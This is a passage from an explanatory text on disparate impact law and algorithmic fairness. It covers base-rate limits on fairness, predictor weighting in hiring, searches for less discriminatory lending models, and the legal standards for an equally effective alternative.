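A business might reply that its gap is unavoidable because the groups have different base rates. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated when this is true. They score a model by its *utility*, the share of qualified people it selects minus λ times the share of unqualified people it selects, where λ is the relative cost of the second kind of mistake. When A has the higher base rate, a model with equal selection rates can match any existing model whose utility is no higher than:

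U* = 1 − min[ n_A/n₊ , λn_B/n₋ ] × (b_A − b_B)

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants, and b is a group's base rate. The two terms in the brackets correspond to two ways to equalise a perfect model's selection rates, either by rejecting qualified people from group A or by accepting unqualified people from group B. The formula uses whichever reduces accuracy less.

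In the running example, with λ set to 1, a perfect model would select 150 people from A and 50 from B. Accepting 50 unqualified people from B as well would equalise the rates and lower utility by 50/800, so U* is about 0.94. If the employer has only 200 places, U* is about 0.81. Both models in the last table have a utility of 0.70 − 0.075, or 0.625, which is below either figure, so the base rates don't force the employer to accept a ratio of 0.50. But the calculation assumes that somebody knows who can do the job. It shows that the gap isn't mathematically necessary, but not that anyone could build the better model.

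### Changing predictors, cut-offs and weights in hiring

Employers can often raise the ratio more by changing what they measure than by retraining the same model. They can drop an input that adds little, or add one on which the groups differ less. Wee, Newman and colleagues studied one such addition, applicants' interest in different kinds of work, in *Reducing Adverse Impact by Hiring on Vocational Interests* (2025).

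An employer can also use a score less strictly. In the earlier table of cut-offs, the ratio was much higher when the model rejected only the bottom 300 people. The employer could use the model for that first screen and choose among the remaining 700 with a structured interview. It would then have to check the ratio for final offers, because interviewers who value the same things as the model could reject most of the extra people the easier screen let through.

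When an employer uses several predictors, it also has to decide how much weight to give each one. *Combining Predictors to Achieve Optimal Trade-Offs Between Selection Quality and Adverse Impact* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2007) presents a procedure for finding the weights that give the best available trade-offs between predicted performance and adverse impact.

An invented case with two predictors shows how this works. A test has a correlation of 0.40 with job performance, and group A's average score is 0.8 standard deviations above group B's. For an interview, the correlation is 0.35 and the gap is 0.2. The two scores have a correlation of 0.2 with each other. If the test has weight *w* and the interview 1 − *w*, the combined score has:

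correlation with performance = [0.40w + 0.35(1 − w)] / S

gap between groups = [0.8w + 0.2(1 − w)] / S

where S = √[w² + (1 − w)² + 0.4w(1 − w)]

S is the standard deviation of the combined score. With 600 applicants from A, 400 from B, 200 places and scores that follow a bell curve in each group, the expected results are:

| Weight on the test | Correlation with performance | Gap in standard deviations | Ratio for B |
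|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 55% | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 40% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 0% | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Using the test alone is a mistake, because giving it a weight of 25 percent predicts performance better and produces a much higher ratio. The best prediction comes from a weight of 55 percent. From there down, the employer can raise the ratio only by giving up some predictive power, and economists call such combinations *Pareto-optimal*. Lowering the weight from 55 to 40 percent reduces the correlation with performance by about 3 percent and raises the ratio from 0.36 to 0.44. But no weighting reaches 0.8, since even the interview alone gives 0.75.

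De Corte and colleagues found that their weights still performed well when selection conditions differed from those they had planned for. Weights calculated from a small sample are less dependable. *Diversity Shrinkage*, a later study of the method, examined how much of the improvement remains when an employer applies the weights to new people. Both predicted performance and diversity tend to fall, which is another reason to judge the weights on held-out data.

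The original method handled one minority group and one measure of performance, so an employer that tuned its weights for one group could lower the ratio for another without noticing. *Designing Pareto-Optimal Selection Systems for Multiple Minority Subgroups and Multiple Criteria* (De Corte, Sackett and Lievens, 2024) extended the method to several groups and several measures.

### Evidence that the new procedure is job-related

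An employer that raises its ratio still has to show that its procedure is related to the job, especially if the ratio is still low. The Uniform Guidelines recognise three kinds of evidence of this. A *criterion-related* study shows that scores correlate with important parts of job performance. A *content* study shows that the procedure is a fair sample of the work, like a typing test for a typist. A *construct* study shows that the procedure measures a characteristic that matters for success in the job.

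A criterion-related study is usually the most natural way to validate a classifier or a weighted score. The employer should test the score it actually uses, since evidence that the test and the interview each predict performance doesn't justify every way of combining them. A cut-off also needs its own justification. Memphis, for example, lost in court over its lower pass mark.

The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 items of "essential" documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, and considers this burden unlawful. The objection is reasonable for a small employer with an ordinary aptitude test, but weaker for one that builds its own model, because the employer needs most of the same data to know whether the model works.

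### Experiments with lending models

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed a more systematic search in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*. Their program searches all linear models, which add up weighted inputs, for the one with the smallest gap between groups. It accepts only models that refuse no more good borrowers and approve no more bad ones than the lender's current model. If the program finishes without finding an improvement, the lender has evidence that no better linear model exists for those data.

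They measured the gap between groups in wrongful refusals, the share of people in each group whom the model refuses although they would have repaid. Their results therefore give little direct evidence about the adverse impact ratio. They used 10,459 American credit records, 1,000 German ones and 32,561 records from the census income data described earlier. They compared men with women, except in the American credit data, where they compared people with and without a "thin" credit file, one that contains little information.

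The search found a smaller gap in all 18 of its tests, and in 15 of them the improvement held up on new data. The following results on new data are for a standard logistic regression under ordinary conditions:

| Data | Gap in wrongful refusals | Suitable people refused | Unsuitable people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| American credit | 10.2 → 2.3 points | 51.2% → 52.1% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German credit | 6.9 → 4.7 points | 42.4% → 20.9% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
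| Census income | 4.7 → 4.3 points | 84.1% → 82.8% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

The American result is impressive, since most of the gap disappeared while each error rate rose by about one percentage point. The new German model met the limits on the 200 records that the program searched, but on new applicants it approved nearly twice as large a share of the people who would default. Lenders would be unlikely to consider it equivalent. Gillis and colleagues advise lenders to treat such a model as a reason to revisit their own, not as a ready replacement.

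Laufer and colleagues tested a much simpler search. They trained 100 models of the same kind, changing only the random seed or the sample of training records, and kept the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on held-out data. With census income data, this narrowed the gap on new data by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression, and between 0.6 and 1.0 for random forests, which combine many trees. The random forests also gained a little utility, while logistic regression lost some. On the German credit data, where the gap was already small, the search made no significant difference.

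Gains of this size are worth having when they require no tradeoff, but they won't bring a low ratio up to four-fifths. If a lender approves 25 percent of group A and 12.5 percent of group B, raising B's rate by one percentage point moves the ratio only from 0.50 to 0.54.

### How long to search

A lender that keeps training models might always find a slightly better one. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, even with full information about the applicants, but that someone with this information could efficiently get very close to it. This difficulty gives a business a reasonable excuse for not searching for the perfect model, but not for failing to look for a much better one.

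*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for deciding when a lender can stop training new models to find one with a smaller gap between groups. The lender compares the cost of training one more model with the dollar value it places on narrowing the gap. If a model costs $500 and the lender values a reduction of one percentage point at $50,000, it should stop once another model would probably narrow the gap by less than 0.01 points. The method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on that expected gain, which the lender can show a court. In tests on credit and housing data, the gain per model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. The guarantee covers only the kind of retraining the lender has tried, so a new data source or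 a different input could still make a large difference.

Most lenders don't search this thoroughly. Participants in the interviews by Black and colleagues mostly described removing one input at a time and retraining, which several considered outdated for complex models. A few lenders build thousands of candidates and choose the fairest one within 1 or 2 percent of the best performance, while others reject any loss in performance. Participants said examinations by regulators, more than lawsuits, were the main reason lenders searched. The interviews took place before the April 2026 credit rule removed the effects test from Regulation B, so searches have probably become less common since.

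### Is it race-conscious to choose a model by its group results?

If A and B are racial groups, the employer preferred the questionnaire partly because of race. With 200 places, 12 fewer people from A would get offers. Under the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion, preferring the questionnaire for that reason could be intentional discrimination, even though the employer scores everyone the same way.

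The best answer comes from Title VII itself. An employer has to compare group results to know whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, and it would be odd if the employer could be liable under the same statute both for refusing that alternative and for choosing it. The employer also chooses before anyone in the new round applies, and the Court in *Ricci* did not rule out this kind of planning.

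This answer becomes less convincing as the search gets larger. Comparing four models that differ for business reasons is very different from setting a target rate, but training 10,000 models and keeping the one with a ratio closest to 0.80 has much the same effect as training a single model on group outcomes. One bank in the study by Black and colleagues gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can run it because it worries that 150 runs could amount to using the racial data indirectly. Another lender's lawyers approved a broad search that used group results to help choose which models to try next, because no model used group membership directly.

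Many lenders go further and keep all group data from the people who build models. A separate team tests for gaps. According to one engineer, that team would tell the modellers to change a model without showing them the analysis. This protects the lender against the charge that it designed the model around race, but it also makes it harder to find a better model.

Recording a business reason helps, as it does with any change to a procedure. But the more performance the employer gives up, the harder it is to explain the choice by anything except group results.

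### If the alternative must be equally effective

Courts and regulators have described the required alternative differently. *Algorithmic UDAP* quotes three descriptions: "equally effective", "approximately equally effective", and serving the same purpose with less discriminatory effect. According to Hays and colleagues, the Department of Housing and Urban Development said in 2020 that businesses need not accept "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that some extra cost would not by itself rule out an alternative.

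The Office of Legal Counsel takes the strictest view. It requires an alternative practice to perform equally well at no extra cost, and a plaintiff would lose if either point were "reasonably debatable". It relies partly on the Supreme Court's decision in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989). That reliance is questionable because in 1991 Congress told courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. But four justices had already said in *Watson* (1988) that cost was relevant to whether an alternative was equally effective, so the strict view also has some support in the earlier law.

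The choice of wording matters for the four models compared earlier. The retrained model selected one more person who passed the work sample and had a ratio of 0.57, so it would qualify under any wording if its results held up. The model with the questionnaire selected one fewer and had a ratio of 0.67. If the questionnaire costs $5 per applicant, it adds $5,000 to each round. A court that required only approximate equality might well accept this model, but under the strict standard the employer could defeat it by pointing to either the added cost or the one fewer person selected who had passed.

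It is also hard to prove that an alternative model is equally good, even when its results match the employer's. Suppose the two models select entirely different people, and 70 percent of each model's choices pass the work sample. To be 95 percent confident that the alternative is no more than one percentage point worse, a plaintiff would need results for about 11,000 people selected by each model. The plaintiff would need less data if the models selected many of the same people, but a rejected applicant suing over 200 jobs would rarely have enough. Under the strict standard, this uncertainty nearly always favors the employer.

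The problem with a looser standard is that a plaintiff can design a model after seeing the results. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme example of a rule that selects exactly the people with good outcomes in the old data and everyone in the new data. The rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap in selection rates on the new data, but it is useless for choosing among applicants. They propose that a court ask whether the alternative could reasonably be expected to be as accurate as the business's model, with a significantly smaller gap, on people who are not in the existing data. They would judge whether the business did anything wrong using only the data it had before it deployed its model.

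That limit would also protect businesses that search honestly. When Laufer and colleagues retrained random forests on resampled census data, the model with the smallest gap on held-out data also had the smallest gap on new data only 37 percent of the time. An employer's careful records will therefore often show that it rejected a model that later turned out to be fairer. If courts treated those records as proof of discrimination, employers would have a good reason not to search.
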